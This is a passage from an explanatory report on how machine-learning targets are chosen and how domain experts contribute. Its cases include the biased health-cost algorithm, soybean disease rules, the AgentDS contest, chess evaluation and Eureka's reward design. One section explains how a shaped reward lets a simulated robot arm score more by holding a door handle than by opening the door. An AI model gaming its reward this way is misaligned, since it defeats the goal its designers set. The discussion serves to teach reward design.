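When the scores were compared with health, however, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

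The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was a gap between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Every patient had insurance, but poorer people can still find it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Distrust and doctors' attitudes may also matter. In one randomised trial that the article cites, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money goes to Black patients with the same needs.

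### Whether better fitting would have exposed the fault

A simplified calculation shows why a more accurate model of cost would not have helped. Suppose that each chronic illness adds $b$ dollars to a patient's expected cost, and that Black patients cost $d$ dollars less than white patients who are equally ill. If $a$ is the expected cost of a white patient with no chronic illness, a white patient with $h_W$ illnesses costs $a + b h_W$, and a Black patient with $h_B$ illnesses costs $a + b h_B - d$. A perfect model of cost gives them the same score when these amounts are equal, which means that

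$$h_B - h_W = \frac{d}{b}.$$

If $d$ is 1,801 dollars and each illness adds 2,000 dollars to spending (an invented figure), a Black patient must have 0.9 more illnesses than a white patient to get the same score. The gap depends on how spending relates to illness, so it remains even when the model makes no errors.

The usual checks would probably have missed it too. An engineer auditing the algorithm for fairness might well have compared the races on cost, and the algorithm passed that test. For the same reason, adding a limit on the difference in average errors to the objective, as Thomas and colleagues did for students' grades, would have done little good.

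Another common fairness rule, which requires an algorithm to select the same proportion of each group, could have made things worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but already 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so enforcing the rule would have put fewer of them in the programme, even though they were sicker on average.

Checking the target itself is more promising. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a test of "predictive validity" from the social sciences, in which a team checks whether a proposed target predicts other outcomes related to the real goal. Even this test could have falsely reassured a team that looked only at averages. In the researchers' own experiments, the 3% or so of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all the active chronic conditions, more than three times their share. To find the fault, someone had to compare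 the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

Making that comparison requires a reason to suspect that spending understates some people's needs, but no advanced statistics. People who study access to care had such a reason. The article's four researchers worked, between them, at a school of public health, a hospital's departments of medicine and emergency medicine, a health policy centre and a business school.

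### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table covers patients from records held back from training whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

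| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding patients who were expensive and ill, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the third.

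The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its national data. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

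Part of that improvement follows from how the researchers measured bias, because they counted chronic conditions and the new target included health. That count is also a proxy, and it may still understate Black patients' needs. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, and the Black patients in the hospital's data made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients despite being sicker.

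The researchers hoped to include the changes in a later version of the product. They also offered other organisations free help removing bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study. The 84% figure comes from stored records and does not show whether sicker patients later received more care.

Doctors were already involved at the end of the process. When a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the software showed information from the patient's medical records to their primary care doctor and prompted the doctor to consider enrolling them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random, with the same enrolment rate at each level of risk, would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have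 given 26.9%.

In this case, a better target helped much more than expert review of the output. The comparison is not entirely fair to the doctors, because eligibility also depended on factors such as which clinic a patient attended, so they could not choose freely. But each doctor saw only a few patients at a time, which made it hard to notice a pattern across thousands.

### How a convenient target wins

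Passi and Barocas watched a target change step by step in the company they studied. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers leads, which are the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Staff had different ideas of what made a lead good, but they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. They first chose to predict which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the data scientists had too few examples to learn from. The team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Business analysts knew from market research and word of mouth that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team chose to predict whether a person's score was above 500.

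The analysts' knowledge of the trade made the task simple enough to attempt. But many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which spanned the cutoff. The models did barely better than a coin flip, and the company later halted the project. By then one analyst was attributing the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, although the original aim had been to give dealers better leads.

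The targets would also have treated borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of a loan, but it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The cutoff at 500 might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook, while shutting out everyone below it. Passi and Barocas think the fairer target depends on what one cares about most. The staff never openly debated which was fairer, and the available data and the cost of buying more influenced the choice of target far more than anyone's ethical views did.

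### Which experts, and whose values

The health algorithm is strong evidence that a badly chosen target can do great damage that careful fitting cannot repair. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a prediction algorithm, and say that better labels require deep understanding of the domain. Their experiment comes close to the ideal of changing one stage and holding the rest fixed.

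However, they changed only the target, not the people choosing it, so the experiment does not show that domain experts would have chosen better. Many experts had chosen cost. The Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost, and hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools. Cost may seem the obvious target to an actuary, who knows a great deal about medical spending. The developers needed to know that spending falls short of need by different amounts for different groups, and a general invitation to "involve experts" might not have brought in anyone who would raise this.

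Even the right experts have no special authority over what a programme is for. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a college predicts how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a 20,000-dollar scholarship, a college can divide the money among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees, and collect an extra 240,000 dollars over four years. Doing this well takes expertise in admissions, but that expertise cannot show whether raising revenue is the right goal. A college that wanted the most diverse class that could reach a certain graduation rate would need a different target.

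According to Dhami and Mumpower, Adelman concluded from Denver and similar cases that policymakers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones. The philosopher Heather Douglas notes that people widely accept that social and moral values have a role in choosing which scientific projects to pursue. Choosing a model's target is a similar decision.

Facts and values are sometimes hard to separate, though. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines a dispute over whether five gallons of apple juice a year would harm a person. Proving that something has no effect is very hard, so whoever judges the dispute has to decide how much evidence is enough. That decision depends partly on whether it would be worse to ban a harmless drink or to allow a harmful one.

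Even a rough separation helps in the health case. Each of the three models in the experiment is best at finding what it was trained to predict, so none is better than the others on every measure if total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness all matter. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase spending on things like primary care, without reducing costs overall. Someone who knows this has good reason to drop total cost as an aim. On the two remaining aims, the model trained on avoidable cost beats the one trained on total cost. It finds 21.5% of avoidable costs against 18.7%, and 13.0% of chronic conditions against 10.5%.

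Someone who knows how the programmes work can therefore reject the target the industry had been using, but that knowledge isn't enough to choose between the other two. The model trained on avoidable cost finds more of the patients who go on to need emergency care, while the model trained on chronic conditions finds more of the illness and selects more Black patients. A health system has to decide which matters more, and its patients have as much right to a say in that decision as its doctors.

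## Soybean diseases: rules stated by experts and rules learned from their diagnoses

A grower and a plant pathologist both want to know which disease a soybean plant has. The difficulty is getting what the pathologist knows into a computer. Around 1980, researchers at the University of Illinois tried two methods. They asked pathologists how they diagnose disease, and they used a program to derive rules from plants that pathologists had already diagnosed.

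### Getting knowledge out of a specialist

The researchers were building an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and uses it to advise other people. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build some of the first expert systems, called acquiring this knowledge the bottleneck in building them. A program could apply its rules quickly, but an engineer first had to get them from a busy specialist who often could not explain her own decisions. Webb and Wells (1995), in *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition*, still called this a primary bottleneck after two decades of research.

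Knowledge elicitation refers to methods for getting experts to put their knowledge into usable form. In the simplest method, the interview, an engineer asks the specialist which facts she looks for and what she concludes from them, drafts rules, and brings them back for her to correct. Her answers describe how she believes she works, which may differ from her actual practice.

In thinking aloud, the specialist works through a real case and says whatever is on her mind, while the engineer records which facts she uses and in what order. This is closer to her usual work. It works well for slow, deliberate reasoning, but she has little to say if she recognises a disease at a glance.

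The critical decision method starts with a difficult incident the specialist remembers. The interviewer goes through it with her several times, asking at each turning point what she noticed, what else she considered and what a beginner would have missed. The researchers who asked neonatal nurses about specific infections worked this way. The method's weakness is that people's memories of an incident change once they know how it ended.

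When the missing knowledge is a number, such as the chance that a disease will spread in a wet summer, engineers can ask experts to estimate it. Once someone has decided which numbers to ask for, engineers usually ask several specialists separately for a best guess and a range, and check the specialists' judgment on questions with known answers before combining the estimates.

All four methods have trouble with tacit knowledge, which people can act on but cannot fully put into words. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. A pathologist who has seen thousands of diseased leaves may likewise be unable to fully explain how she recognizes a disease. She can still diagnose each plant, and a learning program needs only those diagnoses from her.

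### How PLANT/ds described a diseased plant

In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983) explain how they built the Illinois system, PLANT/ds. The team, which included computer scientists and plant pathologists, first chose 41 descriptors, which this report has called features. These described the plant and its surroundings, from the month and the rainfall to the colour of any cankers on the stem.

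Each descriptor had to help with diagnosis and be something a grower could report reliably without special training or equipment. The team also avoided precision that would not affect a diagnosis. Leaves, for instance, were recorded only as "normal" or "abnormal". The system asked about leaf spots, and whether they had yellow halos, only if the leaves were abnormal.

For the first set of rules, the pathologists described how they diagnose each disease. Their descriptions did not fit easily into plain if-then rules, so the computer scientists allowed conditions to apply only at certain times of year and to be partly met. An expert who thinks bacterial pustule is most likely in August could give August a value of 1, July and September 0.8, June 0.6 and all other months 0.2. The rules also separated significant signs, which a plant with the disease should almost always have, from confirmatory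 signs, which make the diagnosis more likely but are not essential.

A learning program from a family called AQ produced the second set of rules from a few hundred diagnosed cases. As Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) explain in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, an AQ program searches for combinations of conditions that fit every example of one disease and no example of any other.

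The two approaches can produce quite different rules. A natural description of purple seed stain is that it appears in September or October and turns the seeds purple. A plant could meet the learned rule in two ways, one of which was to have normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. The rule did not use colour. Those three conditions were evidently enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other diseases in the data, though they might fail on a seed disease that was not included.

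### Powdery or downy mildew

PLANT/ds scored how well a plant matched each rule. For the pathologists' rules, the score was

$$E = 0.8\,\bar{C}_s + 0.2\,\bar{C}_c,$$

where $\bar{C}_s$ is the average score on the significant signs and $\bar{C}_c$ the average on the confirmatory ones. A sign scores 1 if the plant has it and 0 if not, with values in between for partial matches. The researchers, not the pathologists, chose 0.8 and 0.2.

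Suppose a grower reports a problem in August. Rainfall and temperature are normal, whole fields are affected, and the leaves are abnormal, with mildew on their upper surface and spots without yellow halos. The rule for powdery mildew has three significant signs: a month of August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface. This case has all three. Of the two confirmatory signs, the temperature is right but the rainfall should have been below normal. The score is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$.

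Downy mildew has a longer rule. The month, rainfall, area of damage, leaves, spots and stem all match, but the mildew should be on the lower surface. Another condition requires mouldy, abnormal seeds if the month is September or October, and in August it counts as met. One of the two confirmatory signs is present. Michalski and colleagues give the score as $0.8 \times 0.86 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.79$. (They counted six significant signs out of seven, but the printed rule has eight, which would make the score 0.80.)

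The system names the disease with the highest score and lists any others that score within 0.2 of it and at least 0.65. It would therefore report powdery mildew and list downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, downy mildew would score 0.90 and powdery mildew would score below 0.65.

The example also shows how a rule can lose part of what an expert meant. According to the article, if any significant sign of downy mildew is missing, the disease is probably something else. This plant has its mildew on the wrong side of the leaf but still scores 0.79, because an average gives that sign no more weight than a normal stem. The researchers also tried using the lowest score among the signs, which would have ruled out downy mildew. The average worked better on their cases, so the lowest-score version of the experts' advice was apparently too strict.

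### Stated rules against learned rules

The comparison first appeared in *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules Versus Computer Induction from Examples*, in which Michalski and Chilausky (1980) set the usual method of encoding experts' knowledge against learning from examples. Michalski and colleagues give these results for 340 diseased plants:

| | Pathologists' stated rules | Learned rules |
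|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease anywhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Accounts differ on the number of diseases. According to the 1983 article, PLANT/ds dealt with 17. The 1980 experiment used 15, with 290 cases for training and 340 for testing. The counts for the 1980 experiment come from later sources, including the description file of the *Large Soybean Database* (1988), which Ming Tan and Jeff Schlimmer donated to a public collection. Since both tests had 340 cases, the results in the table probably also cover 15 diseases.

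The stated rules nearly always put the right disease on a list of about three, but they ranked it first in nearly 90 fewer cases than the learned rules did. The pathologists had described one disease at a time, and a good description of one leaf disease can fit another fairly well. The AQ program had to tell the diseases apart by finding conditions for each that the others did not meet.

Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, later ran a version of the experts' rules on the circulated test data, using her own method of scoring matches. Her notes, which Bloedorn (1992) forwarded in *Soybean data explanation*, list the diseases the rules proposed for each type of case. The rules proposed the correct disease for 50 of the 51 plants with frog-eye leaf spot, but they also proposed brown spot and alternaria leaf spot for all 51.

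### Mistakes in the circulated data

Edwards had looked closely at the data because she could not reproduce the published results for the experts' rules by hand, even for simple rules. She found 144 plants recorded as having normal stems but also as lodged, or fallen over. For another 39, the file gave a colour for stem cankers but recorded no cankers.

She found that most of the lodging errors probably came from someone swapping the two answer codes, since the file listed the answers for lodging as "yes, no", whereas similar items put "absent" before "present". Reversing the codes left four contradictions out of 144. The repairs hardly changed her results, because only the rule for brown stem rot used lodging. On average, the rules proposed the correct disease in 83.0% of cases, up from 82.9%.

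Another discrepancy is harder to dismiss. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The ten test cases in the public file had normal or low rainfall, but all 17 cases in a second file, which Edwards obtained from Michalski's group, had normal or high rainfall. She could not determine which was right.

If the public file is wrong and the original experiment used the same values, the program learned a recording error. A test on records with the same error would then have favoured the program's rule over the pathologists' correct one. With only ten test cases, this disease could account for very little of the gap between the two sets of rules. But it is an example of the problem with arrest records, where the test data repeat a mistake in the training data.

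The experts' rules had at least one apparent mistake too. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required low rainfall, but all ten cases in the public file had high rainfall, as did ten of the 17 in the other file. Edwards reversed the condition before running her tests.

### Telling and showing

Pathologists had a large part in the learned rules, so the soybean result was not simply a victory for the computer over the experts. They helped choose the descriptors and diagnosed the training cases. They also diagnosed the test cases, so "correct" meant agreeing with a pathologist. Chakrabarti (2009), in *Simple data mining examples and datasets*, reports that a single pathologist made the diagnoses and gave the interviews for the stated rules. On that account, the learned rules predicted his diagnoses better than the rules he had stated himself, and he was allegedly so impressed that he adopted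 them.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995) make a related objection in *Classification Accuracy*: the learning program had also received background knowledge from experts, so the experiment compared learning plus elicitation with elicitation alone.

The descriptors may account for much of this accuracy. Another program, which used weighted networks, reached 97.1% with the same numbers of training and test cases, according to the database's description file. Both programs were given useful descriptors, such as halos around leaf spots, and did not have to find them. Two quite different methods did almost equally well with as few as ten training examples for some diseases, which would be hard to explain if the descriptors were poor. Einhorn's physicians had likewise coded useful features, which their overall ratings failed to exploit.

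Nobody tested descriptors chosen by people who knew nothing about plants, so the size of the pathologists' contribution is unknown. But once the descriptors are chosen, the experiment does support having pathologists spend their time diagnosing plants rather than explaining how to diagnose them, because rules learned from a few hundred diagnoses were better than the rules the pathologists stated.

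Ben-David and Mandel tried to measure the difference between rules people state and models learned from their judgments, using learning programs with no background knowledge. They asked business students to rate 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude towards students, and then to write down rules for how they had made the ratings. Fourteen students completed both parts. For each student, the researchers fitted several models to 70% of the ratings and tested both the models and the student's rules on the other 30%.

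The average squared error was 0.32 for neural networks, 0.53 for regression and 1.27 for the students' own rules. The neural network was more accurate than the rules for all fourteen students. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.99 on a five-point scale, so guessing the average rating every time would have given an error of about 0.98. On average, the rules predicted the students' own ratings less accurately than that constant guess would have. Writing the rules took most students over an hour, while the ratings took under twenty minutes.

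The participants were students describing a fairly artificial task, and another 25 finished the ratings but did not complete satisfactory rules. The researchers also accepted the first version of each set, whereas builders of expert systems normally revise the rules with the expert many times. A specialist who could see where her rules failed might close much of the gap.

The goal in both experiments was to reproduce someone's judgments. Learned rules have a smaller advantage when they are tested against outcomes. The AQ15 project included records of 286 breast cancer patients whose condition five years after surgery was known. Five specialists predicted whether the cancer would return and were right in 64% of cases. The full set of learned rules was right in 60%, and two shortened sets in 66% and 68%. When the task was to find where a cancer had started, the full rules were right 39% of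 the time, compared with 32% for internists and 42% for oncologists. In these tests the physicians made judgments themselves rather than writing rules, and the learned rules did about as well as they did.

### Letting an expert correct the learner

Some researchers wanted to combine the two kinds of rule. Webb and Wells point out that a learning program can examine every example in a large collection and has no professional habits to bias it. But the program cannot use a fact that nobody recorded, as with the nurses' signs of infection. An expert can supply that fact, and can also draw on books, experience and knowledge of where people will use the system.

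Experts can also choose between rules that fit the data equally well. Suppose every plant with one disease came from a wet field and had tan cankers, and no other plant had either. A program could identify the disease by the wet field, the cankers or both, with no basis in the examples for preferring one. A pathologist might know that the fields were wet only because it rained a lot in that district that year, and so choose the cankers.

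Webb and Wells built a prototype, the Knowledge Factory, that lets an expert make such choices without an engineer's help. The expert and the program communicate mainly through examples, because experts are used to working with cases. For each rule, the program shows the cases the rule gets right, those it gets wrong and those it does not cover. The expert can reject the rule, ask for alternatives that fit the same cases, or enter a counterexample and have the program revise the rule to exclude it. She can also add a new feature partway through without losing earlier work.

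This division of labour suits the soybean results because experts supply features, cases and corrections, and much less often have to explain fully how they think. The 1995 paper describes the design but does not measure whether rules made this way are more accurate than rules from an expert or a program alone.

### People with AI agents against agents alone

An AI agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results, can now do most of the fitting without help. Given a table of data and a target to predict, it writes the program, trains a model and checks its predictions. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still add something when the task depends on knowledge of a particular industry.

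The researchers created 17 prediction tasks in six fields: commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. One task was to predict which patients would return to hospital, and another was to estimate the shelf life of food. The data were synthetic, and the researchers moved some of the information that determined the answer out of the main table and into images, documents or other files. In an earlier dataset about property insurance, they had hidden important facts in photographs of roofs. They checked that standard methods applied to the table alone did worse than methods that made informed use of the other files.

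In October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members competed for ten days, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers later ran AI systems on the same tasks with no human help. Three were agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, each with ten minutes per task. The researchers also had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, each write one program per task without being able to test it.

Scores depended on rank. If $n$ teams entered a task, the team in place $r$ received

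$$q = \frac{n + 1 - r}{n},$$

so the winner got 1 and the last of 20 teams got 0.05. A team that skipped a task got 0. The overall score was the average over the six fields.

| Entrant | Overall score | Place among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best team of people using AI | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 (single program) | 0.415 | 11th |
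| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11th |
| Median team | 0.156 | |

The best teams scored well above every AI system working alone, and the agents scored well above the median team. The median was low partly because teams skipped tasks, while the AI systems attempted all of them. A team that won every task in one field and skipped the other five would score only 0.167. Some of the best teams' lead may come from extra time and attempts, which an agent could also be given. Teams had ten days and up to 100 scored submissions per task, while an agent had ten minutes.

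Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone, but they tested this only against AI alone, because no team had to work without AI. They also did not compare industry specialists with general data scientists. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind, the agent with the highest score.

The evidence about domain knowledge comes from the teams' reports and code. In the healthcare tasks, several participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and made features for how stable the signs were and whether they were recovering. Others added lending rules, such as thresholds for credit risk, and reported better predictions. One team that tried all 17 tasks found that features based on domain knowledge were consistently better than features chosen by AI. Some participants said agents often suggested complicated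 features that lowered their validation scores.

These accounts fit what the Illinois pathologists contributed, since a normal pulse range, like a halo on a leaf, shows the model which differences matter. But Luo and colleagues did not measure how much performance fell without the features, so nobody knows how much of the winning margin the features explain. The tasks were also designed to reward such knowledge, which may help less with ordinary business data. Normal ranges for vital signs are in any medical textbook, and a current language model has almost certainly been trained on them. A fairer test of the participants' knowledge would give one agent their features and an identical agent the raw data, with the same ten days for both.

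## Chess programs and simulated robots: hand-written scoring functions and their replacements

Teams in the AgentDS contest improved their models by adding facts about an industry. Chess programmers did much the same for decades, drawing on centuries of written theory. This knowledge made their programs stronger, but the strongest programs no longer use most of it.

### A chess evaluation written by hand

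A chess program cannot follow most positions to the end of the game because the possible continuations multiply too quickly. Instead, it looks some moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. The formula that produces the score is called the evaluation function.

People used to write this formula themselves. They usually began with material, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and then added terms for other things that strong players look at. A very small evaluation, with invented weights, might be

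$$E = m + 0.3k - 0.25w,$$

where $m$ is White's lead in material, $k$ is how many more pawns White has sheltering the king, and $w$ is how many more weak pawns White has, such as pawns that no other pawn can defend. If White is a pawn ahead but has two fewer pawns in front of the king and three more weak ones, then $E = 1 - 0.6 - 0.75 = -0.35$. The program would slightly prefer Black's position despite White's extra pawn.

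This is a linear model like those Dawes studied, and people supply both the variables and the weights. Stockfish, a free program among the strongest in the world, had a much more detailed scoring function. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it scored positions in steps of about 1/256 of a pawn, and its weights shifted gradually between the middle of the game and the end. The developers tested changes by having versions of the program play each other, and they used the results to decide which of the experts' ideas to keep.

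### Learning to evaluate from games alone

The AI company DeepMind introduced a different method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its program, AlphaZero, had the rules of chess but no piece values, opening theory or human games to learn from. It played against itself, starting with a neural network whose weights were random. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its guess $v(s)$ for each position $s$ moved closer to the final result $z$, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In other words, training reduced the error

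$$(z - v(s))^2.$$

The network also learned to suggest moves worth searching. The first games were nearly random, but some ended in checkmate. Those results improved the network's guesses, which led to better games, and the cycle repeated.

*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that the same design learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). In chess and shogi, it beat programs that relied on game-specific rules of thumb. Each game still needed its own training, and a network trained on chess could not play Go well.

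Stockfish's developers kept their own search method but gradually replaced the hand-written evaluation. In 2020 they added a small neural network that takes basic inputs, such as the positions of the pieces. They kept the old evaluation for five more releases, thinking it might provide useful inputs to the network or the search. In *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying its deletion, they reported that this had not worked. They wrote that the old evaluation was "probably the best of its class" but took up about a quarter of the code and hardly affected the program's strength.

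The program's documentation, reproduced in *SF wiki exploration*, dates the deletion to August 2023 and puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength. By the standard formula, a player with that advantage can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-250/400}} \approx 0.81,$$

or 81% of the available points, with a draw counting as half.

Stockfish 15.1 had already redefined its evaluation score so that +1 stands for a certain likelihood of winning instead of the value of a pawn. For Stockfish 18, released in 2026, the developers could train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They also designed a network that takes threats between pieces as an input. People's ideas about chess can therefore still affect the network's inputs, but nobody has to decide how much a threat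 is worth.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks this pattern is general. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program.

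In Sutton's account, researchers build in what they know, which always helps at first and is satisfying to do. Later their progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. Eventually someone makes a breakthrough by scaling up search and learning instead. Sutton calls this lesson bitter because the method that succeeds is not the one the researchers favored. After a program used massive search to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many specialists objected that people did not play chess that way.

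Sutton also gives examples outside games. In the 1970s, speech recognition programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen. He accepts that the vision networks kept a few built-in assumptions, such as treating a pattern similarly wherever it appears in an image. But he thinks people should build in only methods for discovering things, not what they have already discovered.

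Chess is probably the best evidence for this view. The experts had a long head start, and their evaluation function was excellent for a hand-written one, but its developers looked for a remaining use for it and found none. The chess result also goes further than the comparisons between clinicians and formulas, where experts at least seemed good at choosing the variables.

Sutton's argument is hard to test, however, because it has no time limit. If expert knowledge works better in some field today, a supporter can always reply that there has not yet been enough computation. A hospital that needs a model this year may also be better off using expert knowledge, which Sutton says "always helps in the short term". More computation also doesn't provide more data in every field. A chess program can generate as many new games as its owners can pay for, but a faster computer would not have given Goldberg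 records of more psychiatric patients.

### Why the objective was easy to specify

AlphaZero's designers did not have to know how to play chess well, but they still had to specify the rules and what counted as winning. This was easy because people had settled both long ago. A program can check for checkmate instantly, and a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. Players also seldom mind how a win comes about, as long as it is legal. The score used in training, $S$, was therefore the same as $S^*$, the score that captures what people want.

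The hand-written evaluation was only a means of winning, though it may be mistaken for part of the objective because it is a scoring function that experts wrote. When the developers replaced it, they could check against actual results whether the program had improved.

A simple objective can also lead a program to do things that experts don't expect. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the move, known as "Move 37", to a reward that did not prescribe how to play.

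Even in chess, people sometimes want a program to do something other than win. A coach might want one that gives a ten-year-old an interesting game and makes instructive mistakes. The rules of chess do not define an instructive mistake, so someone who has taught children would have to help specify what counts as one.

### A shaped reward for a robot

For most robot tasks, somebody has to write the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated robot arm that had to open a cabinet door. A trial succeeded if the door's position value passed 0.39. The reward could be given for success alone, which is called a sparse reward, but an arm that starts with random movements may never open the door, and then it has nothing to learn from.

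Engineers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which is known as shaping. Suppose that at each step the arm receives

$$R = 10\,o + 0.1\,e^{-10d},$$

where $o$ is 1 at the moment the door opens and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the distance in metres from the hand to the handle. (The formula and its numbers are invented.) The second term is almost zero when the hand is half a metre away and rises to 0.1 when it reaches the handle, so the arm gets a hint long before it first opens the door.

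The hint can also make leaving the door closed worth more points than opening it. If a trial ends when the door opens and the arm opens it after 100 steps, the arm collects at most $10 + 100 \times 0.1 = 20$ points. It can collect nearly 50 by holding the handle for 500 steps without opening the door, and a better learning algorithm would find this strategy sooner.

One remedy is to reward the arm only for changes in closeness. If $\Phi$ is the closeness score, the arm gets $\Phi_{\text{new}} - \Phi_{\text{old}}$ at each step, and the rewards over a trial add up to $\Phi_{\text{end}} - \Phi_{\text{start}}$, however long the arm waits. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that a version of this bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged. Most engineers, though, use ordinary bonuses and adjust them by trial and error.

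### Eureka

Ma and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4, write reward functions. They gave it a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that listed the available variables. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and a standard learning algorithm trained a simulated robot on each. The system kept the most successful function and gave GPT-4 figures on how the value of each term had changed during training, to use in writing 16 revised versions. Each run had five such rounds, and the researchers did five runs per task.

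GPT-4 wrote rewards for a robot hand that had to turn an object to a target orientation. Its first reward had one term that increased as the object approached the target and another that used the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object. GPT-4 later changed both terms and added a penalty for spinning too fast. As written, the penalty was largest just above the speed limit and shrank as the object spun faster. An engineer reading the code might well have objected, but the system selected rewards by how well the trained hand performed.

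The 29 tasks involved ten kinds of simulated robot. According to the researchers' summary, Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The detailed results show that the 83% includes ties. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of the 20 in another. The experts were reinforcement learning researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task, and it selected the best one using the same measure as the final comparison. But the researchers kept algorithm settings that had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

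In another trial, Eureka started from the expert-written reward instead of its own first attempt. On every task, the resulting reward was better than both the expert's and the one Eureka had written from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter, which they think mostly takes common sense, but are less good at turning those variables into rewards. Dawes concluded much the same about clinicians. The trial fits this idea but does not test it on its own, because Eureka received the experts' whole formula, including its weights.

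The human designers of each task still wrote its measure of success, such as the 0.39 threshold for the cabinet. Some of these measures were debatable. In a task with two blocks to push, a robot got half credit for delivering only the left block and none for delivering only the right.

The measure could also miss what people wanted. Eureka's fastest humanoid runner scored well because the measure was speed. The researchers then had someone describe in everyday language what was wrong with a runner's movements, and GPT-4 used the description to revise the reward. The new runner was somewhat slower, but a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

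### How people write rewards

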